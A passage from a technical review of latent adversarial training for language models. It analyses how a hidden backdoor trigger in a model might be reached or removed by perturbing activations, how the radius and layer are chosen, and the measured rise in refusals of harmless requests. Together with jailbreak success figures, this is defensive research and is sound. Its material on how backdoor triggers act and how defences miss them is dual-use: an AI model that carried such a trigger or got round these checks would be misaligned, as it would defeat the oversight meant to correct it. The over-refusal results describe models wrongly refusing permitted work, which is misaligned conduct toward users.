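| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 74.2 → 65.5 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100 → 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 84.4 → 60.8 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.2 → 35.9 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 |

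Models that became safer also lost more utility. The same settings seem to have put the four models at different points on this trade-off, perhaps because a perturbation of a given length is proportionally larger for a model with small activations. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the radius in every experiment. Someone who uses LAT as a baseline has less reason to tune it than its inventors did, so the capability loss for a typical developer may lie somewhere between the two sets of results.

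The fluency score is also an imperfect measure of lost capability, because a language model judged it on replies to harmful requests. About 23 of the 48 points of utility that Llama-3.1 lost came from fluency. Garbled refusals are a defect, but they aren't a loss of clean performance. Most of the remaining loss came from IFEval, which does use ordinary requests. Assogba and colleagues' stated training objective has no term for ordinary text, although they say they followed the original procedure. If they did leave the term out, that could explain much of the damage.

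### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training often makes a model refuse requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of harmful ones, and their Llama-3 model answered nearly all of them. But later researchers used tests designed to provoke mistaken refusals.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, tested Llama-3-8B on 130 suspicious-sounding but harmless requests from the OR-Bench benchmark. The original model refused 10.0% of them, compared with 18.6% after refusal training, 37.2% after untargeted LAT and 44.6% after targeted LAT. Most of the increase with LAT was therefore beyond what refusal training alone produced. Scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, stayed between 62% and 63% throughout, so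 they didn't reflect this large increase in refusals.

Le and colleagues report that models refused 99.6% of the requests in a harder part of the same benchmark with LAT and 97.3% with their own method, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. It also can't show how much of the problem LAT caused without the original model's refusal rate.

Results can differ widely even for a single trained model. Both *MixAT* and *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) used XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, to evaluate the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The table gives percentages before and after LAT, with MT-Bench scores rescaled to 100.

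| Evaluation of Llama-3-8B | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 63.8 → 61.3 | 83.9 → 82.9 | 100 → 99.8 (own test) |
| *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, released model | 65.9 → 63.8 | 72.4 → 65.4 | 97.2 → 98.0 (XSTest) |
| *MixAT*, released model | 60.8 → 58.3 | 73.3 → 67.3 | 98.0 → 63.6 (XSTest) |
| *MixAT*, retrained model | 60.8 → 55.9 | 73.3 → 72.2 | 98.0 → 84.4 (XSTest) |
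| Yi and colleagues, targeted LAT | 62.6 → 62.2 | – | 90.0 → 55.4 (OR-Bench) |

The released model answered 98% of the XSTest requests in one team's test and 64% in another's. The 98% figure is based on 100 of the requests and averages the verdicts of three classifiers built to recognize harmful text. Such classifiers may be poor at detecting refusals of harmless requests. Differences in how the teams formatted the prompts could also contribute to the gap.

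Retraining the LAT model from the published method changed the results again. The same happened with Circuit Breakers, another defence that changes a model's internal activations. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the public version of Circuit Breakers scored 0.76 points above the original model on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, while a version retrained from the official recipe scored 0.18 points below it.

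Yi and colleagues examined their models' activations to find the cause of the extra refusals. They used a variant of LAT that takes a harmful request and removes part of the average difference between harmful and harmless activations, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Before training, suspicious-sounding harmless requests had activations close to those of other harmless requests. After training, their activations lay between those of harmless and harmful requests.

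Shifting those activations back towards the harmless region during inference reduced refusals from 52% to 36% on Llama-3 and from 83% to 45% on Mistral-7B, which suggests that the position of the activations causes refusals. The shift also raised the success rate of one attack on Mistral-7B from 11% to 26%.

These refusals may come from a label conflict. To get the model to comply with a harmful request, an adversary can push the request's activation towards those of harmless requests, and the penalty then trains the model to refuse at the resulting activation. If a real harmless request produces the same activation, the penalty trains the model to refuse that request too. As with the two prime-number prompts, the resulting loss of capability wouldn't count as over-conservatism.

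### An experiment that would isolate over-conservatism

Over-conservatism can reduce capability by more than the total measured loss, because other parts of the training can improve a model and offset some of the reduction. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, Yi and colleagues' Llama-3 scored 52.4 originally, 59.9 after refusal training and 51.6 after targeted LAT. The LAT score is 0.8 points below the original model's and 8.3 points below the refusal-trained model's. The second comparison is better for judging the effect of the perturbations, provided the two runs otherwise used similar data and settings.

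Isolating over-conservatism would take an experiment that changes only the kind of perturbation. Researchers would start from one model with several planted triggers and keep the data, benign term, layer, radius and number of steps the same in every run. They would freeze the layers below the perturbation, as the definition of over-conservatism requires, and choose triggers that shift activations by less than the radius. The runs would then differ as follows:

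| Perturbation | What the run would measure |
|---|---|
| None | The effect of the refusal and benign data |
| Activations of other real prompts | The cost of good behaviour at reachable activations |
| Adversarial, projected onto typical activations | The effect of restricting the search |
| Random | The effect of perturbation size without a search |
| Adversarial, unrestricted | The full effect of LAT |

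For the real prompts, the adversary would search a large pool for a prompt x′ whose activations lie within the radius of those of the training prompt x. It would pick the one with the highest loss, so that

δ = f(x′) − f(x)

To keep the whole internal state reachable, the model would have to process x′ from the start, with the loss still computed against the answer to x. For some prompts in the pool, the correct answer would differ from the answer to x. Including these prompts would match the definition of the restricted penalty, and a second run without them would show how much this label conflict contributes to the result.

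After training, the researchers would separately measure knowledge, writing and refusals of harmless requests, then test the planted triggers. If unrestricted LAT lost more clean performance than the real-prompt run, the difference would be an estimate of over-conservatism.

That estimate could be too high for two reasons. First, gradient search is a stronger adversary than choosing from a pool, so unrestricted LAT might do more damage simply because its perturbations raise the loss further. Another run could control for this by stopping the gradient search once it matched the loss reached with real prompts. Second, the pool would contain none of the triggers, so the real-prompt model might keep its backdoors along with its capabilities. Adding triggered prompts to the pool in a further run would show how much capability is lost in removing the backdoors when the adversary uses only reachable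 activations.

### The closest existing comparisons

No study covered here ran this whole experiment, but several ran part of it. Casper and colleagues compared LAT with random perturbations of the same size, so LAT's better results on images came from the search for damaging directions. But random perturbations are just as unreachable as adversarial ones, so this comparison can't isolate the capability lost to unreachability.

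Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the perturbations in the Harry Potter experiment to follow the directions in which real activations vary most. The model then scored 0.440 on MMLU with LAT and 0.432 without it, whereas LAT with ordinary perturbations had lowered the score. However, LAT with rescaled perturbations also removed less knowledge of the books. When the prompt included a summary, the model's score for familiarity with the books was 0.119, compared with 0.039 for ordinary LAT. They had also changed which weights the training could update, so the rescaling may not explain all of the difference.

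*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* has a cleaner control. Its method, ReFAT, removes the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. The control used the same refusal and benign data without removing the direction.

| Model | MMLU, control → ReFAT | MT-Bench, control → ReFAT | XSTest requests answered, control → ReFAT |
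|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.0 → 65.2 | 6.85 → 6.98 | 96.4% → 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2 → 58.2 | 6.70 → 6.94 | 88.4% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 52.4 → 52.4 | 6.46 → 6.53 | 88.4% → 88.7% |

ReFAT's perturbation had no measurable downside, and on Llama-3 it cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 29% to 12%. Text almost certainly can't produce the altered activations exactly, so training on unreachable activations doesn't have to reduce capability. But ReFAT uses a direction that real jailbreaks also exploit, while LAT's adversary can choose stranger ones. ReFAT's training data also included 150 examples from XSTest, which probably improved its results on the other XSTest requests. On OR-Bench, Yi and colleagues found that Llama-3 refused 29.2% of harmless requests after ReFAT, compared with 18.6% after refusal training. The refusal rate was about the same under both methods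 for Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B, and slightly lower with ReFAT for Mistral-7B.

*MixAT* comes closest to comparing real prompts with unreachable perturbations, although it perturbs the token vectors rather than a later layer. It trained one model on persuasive rewritings of harmful requests, which are ordinary text, and another on a mixture of rewritings and plain requests, with perturbations added to their token vectors.

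| Model and training | MMLU | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, real text | 60.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, perturbed | 59.1% | 40.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, real text | 56.4% | 94.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, perturbed | 55.8% | 74.0% |

The perturbations hardly affected knowledge but greatly increased refusals of harmless requests. They also made models much safer. On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of harmful requests after training on real text, compared with 15% after training with perturbations. A model trained on enough real text to become equally safe might refuse just as many harmless requests, so the difference in refusals of 20 to 44 points can't all be attributed to over-conservatism.

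## How large the perturbation should be

The perturbation radius ε limits how far the adversary may move an activation. If ε is too small, no allowed perturbation produces the failure that a hidden trigger would cause. If it is too large, the penalty requires the same output from activations that should produce different ones. Papers usually report ε as a bare number, such as 0.05 or 6, but these numbers don't all measure the same thing.

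### What the number measures

The limit may apply to each token or to the whole prompt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) limits the perturbation of each token vector to a length of 0.05, so the total perturbation of an n-token prompt can reach 0.05√n, or 0.5 for 100 tokens. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses 0.05 for this kind of training, but its formula applies the limit to the perturbation as a whole. Taken literally, the formula limits the total length to 0.05, a tenth of what the per-token limit allows on a 100-token prompt, though the adversary could put all of it on one token.

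The choice of norm makes a bigger difference. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a limit of ε on each number allows a Euclidean length of up to 64ε, because √4,096 = 64.

The number of perturbed layers also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers and limit the size of each perturbation separately. Layers add to the residual stream, so a perturbation at layer 8 is still present at layer 30 unless the layers in between cancel it. If each limit is ε, four perturbations in the same direction can therefore add up to 4ε.

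Finally, the same ε is a smaller change to a longer activation. Layers rescale their input before processing it, so their updates depend mainly on the activation's direction. If an activation has length r, a perturbation of length ε (less than r) can turn it by at most the angle whose sine is ε/r. Activations from real text generally get longer as they pass through a model, according to Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. Suppose an activation has length 10 at layer 8 and grows by 5% per layer, and ε is 3 throughout:

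| Layer | Activation length | ε as a share of length | Largest turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.0 | 30% | 17° |
| 16 | 14.8 | 20% | 12° |
| 24 | 21.8 | 14% | 8° |
| 30 | 29.3 | 10% | 6° |

ε would have to be about 8.8 at layer 30 to allow the same change in direction as at layer 8. Setting ε to a fixed fraction of each activation's length would make this adjustment automatically and make radii easier to compare between models. It might also have reduced the large differences that Assogba and colleagues found when they used one radius for four models.

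A proportional limit would give the adversary an enormous perturbation at the first token in some models, because that token's activation can become extremely long. If the limit is fixed and training can change the layers below the perturbation, those layers could produce longer activations, which would make ε relatively smaller without making the model any safer.

### Distance to the trigger and distance to a conflict

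Two distances determine whether a suitable radius exists. The first, D, is the distance from an ordinary activation to the nearest point where the trigger's effect begins. The second, C, is half the distance from that activation to the nearest ordinary activation that needs a different output.

A ball that extends equally in every direction reaches the trigger's effect only if its radius ε is greater than D. Once ε exceeds C, the balls around the two ordinary activations overlap, and the penalty requires two different outputs at the same point. Any ε greater than D and less than C avoids this conflict and still reaches the trigger's effect, but such a radius exists only if D is less than C. In the two-coordinate example, D was 2 and C was 1, so no square could reach the trigger's effect without a conflict.

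When the perturbation radius is between C and 2C, the two balls overlap, but the overlap may contain only unreachable activations. At 2C, each ball reaches the other ordinary activation, which creates a label conflict there. Refusal training allows a larger radius because the adversary perturbs only the harmful requests. The harmless requests have no balls around them, so conflict starts at 2C instead of C.

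Both distances vary from prompt to prompt. A few conflicts, like the one between the two prime-number prompts, probably start at small radii, and more appear as ε grows. D varies too, but the adversary may need to reach the trigger's effect from only some prompts if the training carries over to the rest.

Nobody can measure D for an unknown trigger, but researchers can estimate it for one they planted. They can run a prompt with and without the trigger, subtract the untriggered activation from the triggered one, and add a growing fraction of the difference to the untriggered activation until the bad behaviour appears. The length of the added vector is an upper limit on D, since a smaller perturbation in another direction may also work. In the image classifiers of Abad and colleagues, adding 60% of the average difference was enough to produce the attacker's class about 90% of the time, so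 D can be well below the distance to the triggered activation. A developer could estimate D for many planted triggers and choose a radius that exceeds most of the estimates, but an unknown trigger may not resemble the planted ones.

Even a radius greater than D doesn't guarantee that the adversary finds the failure. Suppose the trigger acts through a threshold, such as max(0, b − 2). While b is below 2, raising it slightly has no effect, so the gradient doesn't move the search in that direction. Starting from a random perturbation helps little, because in 4,096 dimensions a random perturbation of length ε typically moves an activation by only about ε/64 along any particular direction. Moving b by 2 would therefore take a random perturbation of length about 128.

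### A switch outside the ball

A commenter objected to Jermyn's proposal by raising the case of a very large switch, which is a case where D is large. Suppose the RSA-2048 model starts behaving badly when the switch reaches 50, and the Surgeon may change each number by at most 1. The Surgeon then can't turn the switch on directly, and the only small changes in earlier layers that turn it on may be ones that imitate an input containing the factors.

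In the comments on *Latent Adversarial Training*, the same person suggested giving the Surgeon a total budget for a few large changes or many small ones. The budget could limit the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) or the Euclidean length of the change vector (the L2 norm). A budget of 50 in either norm is enough to turn on the switch. If the Surgeon spreads that budget evenly over 4,096 numbers, it can change each by about 0.012 under L1 or 0.78 under L2.

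The L2 budget allows a perturbation of length 50, which is longer than any activation in the table above. Such a perturbation can cancel the original activation and replace it with one pointing in any direction. The Surgeon can therefore force failures in harmless models too.

The L1 budget limits changes spread over many numbers much more tightly than the L2 budget does. Changing every number by 0.012 uses an L1 budget of about 50, and the change has a Euclidean length of only 0.78. But a small L1 budget is enough to reach the switch only if the model stores the switch in a single number. If the switch is a direction spread evenly over all 4,096 numbers, moving 50 along it takes an L1 budget of 3,200, whereas the L2 budget needed is 50 in both cases.

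Jermyn agreed that a small cap on each number was a problem and wanted the cap to depend on the model's weights. If weights and inputs are around 1, a network with d layers of N neurons can produce activations of at most about N^d. Jermyn proposed that no edit should exceed this bound. For 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, the bound is more than 10^115, so it would hardly restrict anything. Jermyn noted that multiplying the largest eigenvalues of each layer's weights gives a tighter bound.

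Jermyn also suggested replacing the hard limit with a penalty on the size of the edits. The Surgeon could then make a large edit if it did enough damage. Developers would no longer have to choose ε, but they would have to decide how much damage justifies an edit of a given size.

### Why a small perturbation may have no effect

The discussion so far treats activation space as if only distance mattered. Finlayson and colleagues studied how the layers themselves respond to an altered activation, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew a circle through a real activation x, centred on the origin:

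γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is the direction of x, u is a direction perpendicular to x, and θ is the angle from x. Every point on the circle has the same length as x, so the test changes only direction. The researchers passed these points through one or more layers and measured how much longer each vector became and how fast the output moved as θ changed. They avoided straight lines because activations far out along a line are very long, and a layer does little more than add a constant vector to them. In some experiments they removed all the surrounding text except the start-of-sequence marker.

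The layers lengthened vectors only modestly near a real activation, and the lengthening was much greater further round the circle. Within the low-growth region, there was often a small peak in growth at the real activation.

Finlayson and colleagues then tried synthetic activations, including random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. These also fell in the low-growth region, but not on the peak, and at many layers they became shorter. Growth alone often distinguished real activations from synthetic ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a random real activation above a random synthetic one, where guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer of each model, AUROC was 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. Some layers separated them much less well, with a score of 0.555 near the end of Llama. So an activation can match the overall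 statistics of real ones while the layers still process it differently.

As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers gradually move unusual activations towards regions that real ones occupy.

Within these regions, which they call basins, turning the input slightly changes the output relatively little. On a circle through two real activations, the output changed slowly near each one and quickly in between, so a barrier separated them. Pairs of synthetic activations generally had no such barrier. Barrier height distinguished real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. The difference appeared after several layers but not after one.

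Steering seems to work by moving activations across these barriers. In Llama-3-8B, refusals and compliant answers fell into different basins along the refusal direction. The researchers asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and later tokens tended to fall in that basin without further steering.

They also steered Llama-3.1-8B from English to Chinese. On ordinary web text, the best fixed strength made the next token Chinese 74.8% of the time. Choosing a strength for each activation so that it landed in the Chinese basin raised this to 77.9%. The distance to another behaviour therefore varies between activations, so a single ε will be too small for some and larger than necessary for others.

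These results suggest, but don't establish, that the effect of ε on a particular prompt doesn't grow smoothly. Later layers may correct a small perturbation, in which case the penalty has little to fix and does little harm. A slightly larger perturbation may cross a barrier and produce a different behaviour. If a hidden trigger has its own basin, D is roughly the distance to that basin's edge, and a radius slightly smaller than that distance might give almost no protection.

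The direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size. Along random directions, the output changed fastest when the activation had turned about 90° from the original. The perturbations in the table above turn it by at most 17°. Random perturbations of that size probably stay in the same basin, so the adversary has to find a direction in which the basin's edge is closer. However, the study didn't include hidden triggers or adversarial training, and LAT may change the basins as it updates the weights.

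### A theory of the radius

Fu and Wang's main contribution is to explain mathematically why training on perturbed token vectors protects against attacks on the input itself. They analyse a simplified transformer with linear attention on a regression task. Each prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = w · xᵢ, and a new x whose y the model has to predict. The weights w differ between prompts, so the model has to infer them from the examples. An embedding matrix W turns each x into a vector Wx, much as a language model turns a token into a vector.

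During training, the adversary adds a perturbation of length at most ε to the vector of each example. During testing, it can change only the inputs. It alters the last M examples by up to ρ each, which is meant to resemble a jailbreak that adds a suffix to a request. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under the worst such attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained W, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A stronger attack (larger M or ρ) raises the bound, and a larger training radius lowers it. The O(1) term remains no matter how large ε is.

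The formula also supports measuring ε relative to the size of the vectors. If W stretches all d directions by the same factor s, the fraction simplifies to

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · d / (1 + (ε/s)⁴)

Only the ratio ε/s matters here. Doubling the length of every vector has the same effect on the bound as halving the radius.

The theorem doesn't track performance on unperturbed prompts separately, but Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model shows what happens to it. For one-dimensional inputs with variance 1 and a large number of examples, the formula reduces to

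prediction = correct answer × 1 / (1 + (ε/s)²)

The table compares this with the part of the bound that depends on ε, for a fixed s:

| ε/s | Bound term, relative to ε = 0 | Prediction as a share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

A large radius makes this model robust partly by making it respond less to everything. At ε = 2s, its output on every ordinary prompt is a fifth of the correct value. The two-coordinate model failed in the same way when training drove w to zero. The theory leaves out the separate term for ordinary text that language-model training usually includes.

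The theory also avoids the problem of unreachable activations, because its inputs are continuous and the theorem requires the vectors to have no more dimensions than the inputs. If σ_min is above zero, every perturbed vector is then Wx for some real input x. Text is discrete, so some perturbed vectors in a language model are unreachable. The theorem gives a reason to expect protection to carry over from vectors to inputs, but it can't be used to estimate how much capability a model loses as a result of unreachable vectors.

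### One radius, six models

Fu and Wang also trained six language models with ε fixed at 0.05. The table gives two percentages for each model, before and after training. One is the success rate of an automated suffix attack. The other measures usefulness by how often a judge model preferred the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|
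| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

The loss of usefulness ranged from 14 to 75 points. If the models' token vectors differ in length, the same radius was a larger relative change for some models than for others, which should matter according to the theory. But the models also differ in many other ways, and the comparison includes no version trained without perturbations.

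Fu and Wang tried to improve the trade-off by adding a term that makes the singular values of the embedding matrix more equal. The share of Vicuna's replies that the judge preferred rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, and its robustness weakened only slightly, but for Llama-3.1 the share fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. They also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so the improvement may not be due to the new term. Varying its strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect.

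### Radii that researchers chose by testing

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) varied the radius ε in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people", while an adversary perturbed the token vectors and four layers to make it agree. The attack success rate fell steadily as ε grew, with little further gain beyond ε = 1. Each prompt could still have a sharp threshold, because an average over many prompts will change smoothly if their thresholds differ.

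The levelling-off may occur because most of the relevant failures lie within a distance of 1, or because the search rarely moves further than that even when the radius allows it. A search of K steps of length η, starting from zero, can't travel further than Kη, whatever the radius. Reporting the lengths of the perturbations the adversary found would help distinguish these explanations.

Merzouk and colleagues used ε = 6 in their main experiments because it was well past where the gains levelled off, and they kept this value for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. This is good reason to think robustness isn't sensitive to the exact radius. But they report only attack success for the sweep, so we can't tell from it whether ε = 6 does more damage than ε = 1. If the damage keeps growing after the gains level off, the smaller radius is better.

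A radius of 6 didn't ruin the model, at least in a short run. The researchers stopped training after 30 steps, when scores on standard tests were about to decline. The model then refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 53% before training. LAT on harmful requests raised refusals to 99% at a similar level of safety. (Le and colleagues had reported 97.3% for the personality method on the same benchmark.) Over-refusal evidently depends on what the penalty trains the model to do and for how long, as well as on the radius.

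He and colleagues searched for the best combination of layer and radius in models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their search chose a different radius for each model:

| Model | Best radius | Clean accuracy, undefended → LAT | Suffix attack success, undefended → LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 98% → 95% | 97% → 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.5 | 100% → 95% | 99% → 10% |
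| Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 | 97% → 96% | 97% → 14% |

The best layer also differed between models, so the differences in radius may partly reflect depth. The adversary took eight steps of length ε/5, enough to reach the limit in every case. The version of LAT that He and colleagues developed, which takes less compute, used radii between 0.2 and 0.5.

The same kind of training did much worse on a password-checking task. The prompts were only 12 to 20 tokens long, and the attack added 10 more. After LAT, clean accuracy was perfect, but the attack still succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 92% without any defence. Training on actual attack text cut the rate to 4%. He and colleagues suggest that LAT transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt. Such a suffix may move activations outside the balls, where the model fails at reachable activations the penalty never covered.

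Researchers can choose a radius by testing only if they can measure the failure they want to prevent. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a sweep in each of their experiments and found that perturbation size substantially affected the results. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, used LAT to stop models from repeating private information. They could count the leaks at each setting, so they chose their settings through an extensive search that balanced leaks against usefulness. A developer worried about an unknown trigger can't measure the failures it causes, and a radius tuned on jailbreaks may be smaller than that trigger's D. The closest substitute is to test planted triggers with a range of measured distances, provided the developer records the triggers' success rates, clean performance and refusals of harmless requests at every radius.

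## Which layer to perturb

The right size for a perturbation depends partly on which layer it is added to. Early activations mostly encode individual words and their neighbours. The middle layers combine these into more abstract features, such as whether a request is harmful, and the last layers turn the result into a choice of next word. A perturbation changes the input to every later layer, so the choice of layer also determines which computations it can disturb.

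### One trigger at three depths

Suppose a 32-layer model has a hidden trigger. Layer 10 detects the trigger and writes a flag, which is a fixed direction in the residual stream. Layers 11 to 20 read the flag and plan a harmful reply, and layers 21 to 32 put the reply into words. The developers don't know the trigger, so they perturb the model's activations on a harmless prompt.

At layer 4, the detector hasn't run yet, so the adversary can try to alter the activations to make layer 10 detect a trigger that isn't there. This may require imitating a few token vectors for a keyword trigger, but supplying the factors for the RSA-2048 model. If the adversary succeeds, both the detector and the response become active, and training can weaken either.

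As a shortcut that doesn't require the factors, the adversary can also write the flag at layer 4 and let the residual stream carry it to layer 11. This fails if the layers in between cancel the flag or use its direction for something else, or if layer 10 writes a strong "no" when it finds no trigger. It also takes a perturbation that is large relative to the activation. If activations have length 10 at layer 8 and grow by 5% per layer, a flag of length 3 is 36% of an activation's length at layer 4 and 22% at layer 14.

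If the adversary perturbs layer 14, the detector has already run without producing the flag. The adversary can add the flag directly, however hard it would be to compute from text. Layers 15 to 20 then produce the harmful reply, and training can make them stop responding to the flag. Because the detector is inactive on this prompt, training leaves it mostly unchanged. When the real trigger appears, layer 10 will still write the flag, and the model is safe only if the later layers no longer respond to it.

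By layer 28, the model has assembled a harmless reply, and the adversary has to overwrite it with a harmful one. Training can make the last few layers resist this overwriting. But when the real trigger appears, the model assembles a harmful reply in the usual way, and the activations that reach these layers may look nothing like the ones the adversary produced.

Closer still to the output, the adversary can force any word. Leaving out the final rescaling, a model scores each word t by w_t · h, where h is the last activation and w_t is a vector belonging to the word. If the leading word is ahead of "kill" by a margin m, the shortest perturbation that closes the gap has length

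m / ‖w_kill − w_lead‖

With a margin of 10 and word vectors that are 2 apart, a perturbation slightly longer than 5 in the right direction makes the model output "kill", however safe the model is. Jermyn wanted to avoid this failure by keeping the Surgeon away from the last layers. Training can move ordinary activations further from the point where the model outputs "kill", but that is unrelated to whether the model has a hidden trigger.

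### The layers researchers chose

Casper and colleagues tried a range of layers and kept the ones where both clean and robust performance were good. In transformers, these were early layers, layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values inside the attention heads, but perturbing the residual stream consistently worked better.

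In the image classifier, LAT perturbed the activations after the last residual block, where little remains except averaging and the final classification. LAT's clearest successes were in this image model, perturbed near its output, while results were mixed in language models perturbed near their input. The models and tasks differ too much for this comparison to show that perturbing a later layer is better.

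Their conclusion that LAT usually beats ordinary adversarial training applies to LAT at its best layer. Ordinary adversarial training has no layer to choose, so LAT had an extra setting to tune. A developer facing an unknown trigger can't tune the layer this way, just as they can't tune the radius.

Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, and settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers. They used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks, and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors. Layer 30 is close enough to the output to raise Jermyn's worry, but they perturbed only the prompt, so the adversary couldn't directly control most of the reply's words. A perturbation to the prompt at layer 30 can influence later words only through attention in the last two layers.

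In their unlearning experiments, a shift of one layer mattered. With the unlearning method that scrambles activations on forbidden text, LAT helped most when the adversary perturbed the layer just before the scrambled one. Perturbing one layer earlier required a smaller radius, because otherwise the adversary kept the model from unlearning at all.

Merzouk and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using their personality training on Qwen3-8B. When the adversary could perturb only one layer, perturbing one of layers 8 to 16 reduced jailbreaks most. Perturbing only the token vectors or the final layers was much less effective. They suggest that the relevant features are most accessible in the middle layers, after the model has processed the surface wording but before it has determined its output. Perturbing the token vectors and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together reached a given level of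 safety in fewer training steps than perturbing any single layer.

This is good evidence that the middle layers suit jailbreak training in that model, but weaker evidence about depth in general. If the radius was the same at every layer, the late perturbations were smaller relative to the activations, which may partly explain why they had less effect. Like the radius sweep, the comparison covers only attack success.

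Sheshadri et al. and Casper et al. both report that LAT's results depend heavily on the layer perturbed. For a hidden trigger, the best layer depends on where the model detects the trigger, which can differ between triggers, even within the same model.

### Choosing a layer by its dimension

In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) propose a general rule of perturbing the layer whose activations have the lowest intrinsic dimension. They wanted to explain why the effects of adversarial training vary between kinds of model. Image classifiers become much more robust but less accurate on clean images. Encoder language models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once and often serve as classifiers, become somewhat more robust and lose little accuracy. Decoder models such as Llama, which generate text token by token,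 have become more robust when researchers perturbed several layers.

Their explanation is that off-manifold adversarial examples improve robustness, while on-manifold ones improve generalization (performance on new clean data). The mix of the two would then depend on the layer.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) define these terms. They collect a layer's activations on a dataset, normalize them, and find the directions in which they vary most. If the columns of U are the first k of these directions, the projection error of an activation h is the part that they can't reproduce:

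e(h) = h − UUᵀh

They choose the smallest k that keeps the dataset's total error within a threshold γ. An adversarial example is off-manifold at that layer if its own error is larger than γ.

This definition treats the manifold as flat. If the real activations formed a circle, two directions would reproduce every point in its plane, so the empty centre would count as on-manifold. The definition also measures how typical an activation is, not whether an input can produce it, so a triggered activation could count as off-manifold.

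The researchers estimate intrinsic dimension separately, from each activation's two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the activations locally fill I dimensions evenly, the ratio has density Iμ^−(I+1), and so

P(μ > m) = m^−I

On a line, where I is 1, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases. In ten dimensions, this happens in about one in 1,000 cases, because there is much more room just beyond the first neighbour. The method finds the I that best fits the observed ratios of the two distances. Dividing I by the layer's number of dimensions, d, gives the normalized dimension.

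When the normalized dimension I/d (the manifold's dimension divided by the activation space's) is low, more directions lead off the manifold. If the manifold is flat, a random perturbation has, on average, a fraction I/d of its squared length along it. In BERT's 768-dimensional activation space, that fraction would be 2.6% for a 20-dimensional manifold and 10.4% for an 80-dimensional one. Random perturbations would be mostly off-manifold in both cases, so any large difference between layers has to come from the directions the adversary chooses.

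In BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, normalized dimension fell with depth and the projection error of adversarial examples rose. But in three decoders (Llama-2-7B, Vicuna and Mistral-7B) and three image models, dimension was lowest in the first layer and rose with depth. Adversarial training usually perturbs the input or the first layer. This would produce mostly on-manifold examples in encoders and off-manifold ones in the other models, which matches the pattern the researchers set out to explain.

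Their method, SMAAT, measures every layer's dimension once, then perturbs the layer with the lowest. For encoders this was always the last layer, just before the classifier. They froze everything below it and trained only what came after. The table compares SMAAT with ordinary training and with FreeLB++, which perturbs the first layer. It gives BERT's accuracy on clean text, followed by its average accuracy under three word-replacement attacks.

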